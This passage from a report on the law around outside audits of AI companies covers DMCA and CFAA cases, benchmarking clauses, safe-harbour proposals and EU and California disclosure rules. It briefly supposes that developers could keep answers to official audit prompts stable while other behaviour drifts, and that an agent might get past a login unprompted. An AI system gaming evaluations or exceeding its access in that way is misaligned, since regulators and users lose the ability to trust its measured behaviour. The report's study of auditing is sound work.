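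Google also sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, in California, and has so far lost, though the judge hasn't ruled that scraping is lawful. In July, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the part of the case about results pages with no copyrighted content and let Google rewrite the rest, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google’s DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that she dismissed the new version in November but gave Google until November 30 to try again.

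Google's complaint failed because it alleged that Google held licences for some of the content but gave too little detail about their terms. Better measurements would not have fixed this. Reddit, by contrast, described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, including a duty to protect the text from unauthorised access. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies should document who may use their data and who may protect it. A website owner who plans to rely on a planted token should therefore also have contracts ready that set out these rights.

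A robots.txt file gives a website owner less legal protection than SearchGuard might. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed two of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI and part of a third in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI circumvented an access control by crawling pages that were off limits under the publisher's robots.txt file. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the judge held that instructions to bots aren't the kind of technological measure the DMCA protects. Other claims survived, including one that ChatGPT's answers infringe Ziff Davis's copyright, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

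A perfect log of a crawler ignoring robots.txt may therefore prove that a company broke a promise without proving that it violated this law. The log could still support a deception case if the promise covered the crawler and mattered to the people who relied on it.

### Contracts and computer-access law

Outsiders who measure companies' conduct face legal risks that depend heavily on where they collect their data. Website owners need nobody's permission to read their own site's logs, and recording traffic on one's own laptop carries little risk. Testers who open an account, however, have to accept the company's terms.

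Abraham and Bucknall, who also produced the Silent Updates Scorecard, read the terms of nine AI developers and found that six restrict benchmarking in ways that could reach an auditor:

| Terms | Developers |
|---|---|
| Explicit restriction on benchmarking | Cohere |
| Restriction on building competing products, which could extend to benchmarking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI |
| No restriction found | Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 |

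The count of six may overstate the problem, because five of those developers don't ban benchmarking outright. An academic who publishes an audit isn't obviously building a competing product. But the uncertainty can deter people, and companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, and press reports described benchmarking as one of its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

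For most testers, the most likely penalty for breaking these terms is losing the account. A more serious worry has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, an auditor who used a false name could be committing a crime.

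Two rulings have made courts much less likely to treat breaking a website's terms as a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington concluded that this wouldn't violate the CFAA. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not those who misuse access they already have.

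Testers still face some legal risk because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract, and not just a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits, and *Sandvig* doesn't bind other courts. Testers who continue after a company has told them to stop and blocked them are in a weaker legal position. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook in those circumstances.

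Testers can't shift responsibility to software. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law, as Techdirt reported. It can be hard to say which person that is. If a researcher tells an agent to audit a website and the agent gets past a login page without being told to, the researcher, the agent's developer or both might be blamed.

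### Anti-circumvention law and auditors

Engelmayer's ruling may help website owners hold AI companies to account, but its reasoning could also be used against auditors. He treated a system that admits people and blocks programs as an access control. Researchers often automate their visits, and some make them look human so that the company can't recognise the test. If they solve a CAPTCHA automatically to reach copyrighted text, a company could accuse them of doing what Reddit says SerpApi did. The scale and purpose would be very different, but the basic ban on circumvention has no general exception for research.

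The DMCA has some narrow exemptions, including one for good-faith research into security flaws, and the US Copyright Office considers requests for new ones every three years. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to cover tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' terms rather than from the DMCA. This makes the DMCA less of a worry for people who only send prompts through an account, but it also means that a new exemption wouldn't have protected their accounts.

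Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA. Like the security exemption, the policy is limited to security research, and a test of whether an API serves the model it names looks for a false statement, which is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

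A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they met certain conditions. Abraham and Bucknall propose one for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest the conditions could include disclosing methods, having no commercial purpose, and notifying the provider within a fixed period. They compare the safe harbour to existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

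Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for safety research and auditing, but want them to be targeted and to depend on following established good practice. They worry about a "liability gap", in which someone is harmed and nobody is liable. If an auditor got a chatbot to reveal a stranger's medical details and then published them, a broad safe harbour might leave the stranger without a remedy. A narrower one could protect the testing but not careless handling of what it uncovers.

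Companies can object that a competitor could send millions of prompts, call it an audit, and train its own model on the answers. Requiring a non-commercial purpose helps with this, but it could exclude newspapers, Cloudflare, TollBit and paid auditors, who have done much of the work so far. A query limit would be fairer to them, since an *API-TAIL* audit needs only 200 queries, too few to be much use for copying a model.

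If researchers notify a provider before an audit, it can behave well while the audit lasts. The proposal doesn't specify when they would notify the provider, so a rule could let them do it after they collect their data but before they publish. The provider could then point out mistakes but not influence the answers.

Protection from lawsuits would also be of limited use to a researcher whose account the provider has closed. A safe harbour would need to protect access too, especially for repeated probing. It might require a provider to give a reason before suspending a researcher and to let someone independent review the decision.

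### When a voluntary promise becomes a duty

So far, most of the statements that outsiders test have been ones that companies chose to make and can withdraw, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT-User. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about training data, and an EU code turns a common promise about crawlers into a formal commitment:

| Rule | What the developer has to do | What outsiders can check |
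|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign its copyright chapter | Use training crawlers that read and follow robots.txt | Whether an identified training crawler fetches closed pages |
| EU training-data summary | Describe the main sources of data, name its crawlers and list the web domains that supplied the most content | Whether a crawler in a site's log is missing, or a site that opted out is on the list |
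| California's AB 2013 | Summarise its datasets, including whether it bought or licensed them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material | Whether the summary covers each required item and agrees with the EU one |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including machine-readable opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

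The code's rule on crawlers covers those that other companies run on a signatory's behalf, so the signatory's promise extends to some of its suppliers' conduct. The code has no equivalent rule for datasets that a company buys ready-made. The crawler rule concerns crawling for training, so a request from ChatGPT-User for a closed page wouldn't by itself violate it.

The training-data summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Large developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Most websites won't be on the list, so a site's absence doesn't mean the developer left it out of the training data. But if a newspaper blocked a developer's crawlers from its whole site in 2023 and finds its domain in a summary that covers only 2025, it has good reason to ask how the developer got the text. If the summary also covered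 2022, it would prove much less, because the developer could have collected the text before the block.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of datasets, but only in a "high-level summary", and they may give the amount of data as a range. A developer that writes "publicly available websites" gives an outsider almost nothing to test. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

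Neither summary shows whether a model was trained on a particular page. But the requirement to publish them means companies can no longer protect themselves by being vague. A developer that publishes nothing, or leaves out a required item, is breaking the rules even if no one finds a false statement.

### From an outside measurement to internal records

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or by other technical means, and require a developer to fix a problem. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

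A website owner can't make the Commission act. The AI Act gives a formal right of complaint to companies that build products on a model, but not to publishers whose pages it was trained on. Under the code, copyright holders can complain directly to a company that signed it. They can also send their logs to the Commission. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a serious risk from a model, which can lead to an evaluation.

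A test of one product may not justify action against another. None of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model its chatbot was using. A regulator who finds a problem in the chatbot therefore can't assume that it also affects businesses using the API, and would have to ask the developer or test both.

Abraham and Bucknall also want measurements to trigger duties automatically. The AI Act and the guidance on it rely on terms such as "substantial modification" without saying how large a change in a model's behaviour has to be. They propose three triggers:

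- If a change gives a system a new dangerous ability, or greatly alters how often it refuses harmful requests, the developer has to repeat its safety evaluation.
- If answers to a large set of prompts drift past a set threshold, the developer has to update its documentation.
- If the developer changes a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter, it has to log and disclose the change, even if nobody has noticed a difference.

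Outsiders could help enforce the first two by probing the system themselves. The third depends on the developer's honesty, although a sudden shift in behaviour with no logged change would be reason to investigate. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers might keep answers to the official prompts stable while other behaviour changed. They suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones.

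Brundage and colleagues propose dividing audits in a similar way. Automated monitoring would track fast-changing parts of a company's systems, such as the behaviour of its API, and a major change or incident would trigger a deeper review with access to internal information.

Outside measurements remain useful once an investigator has access to a developer's records. Suppose a publisher's log contains a request, signed with the developer's key, for a page that was closed to the developer's training crawler. If the developer then gives the Commission crawl records that omit this request, the log would show that the records were incomplete. Supplying incomplete information in response to a formal request can itself lead to a fine.
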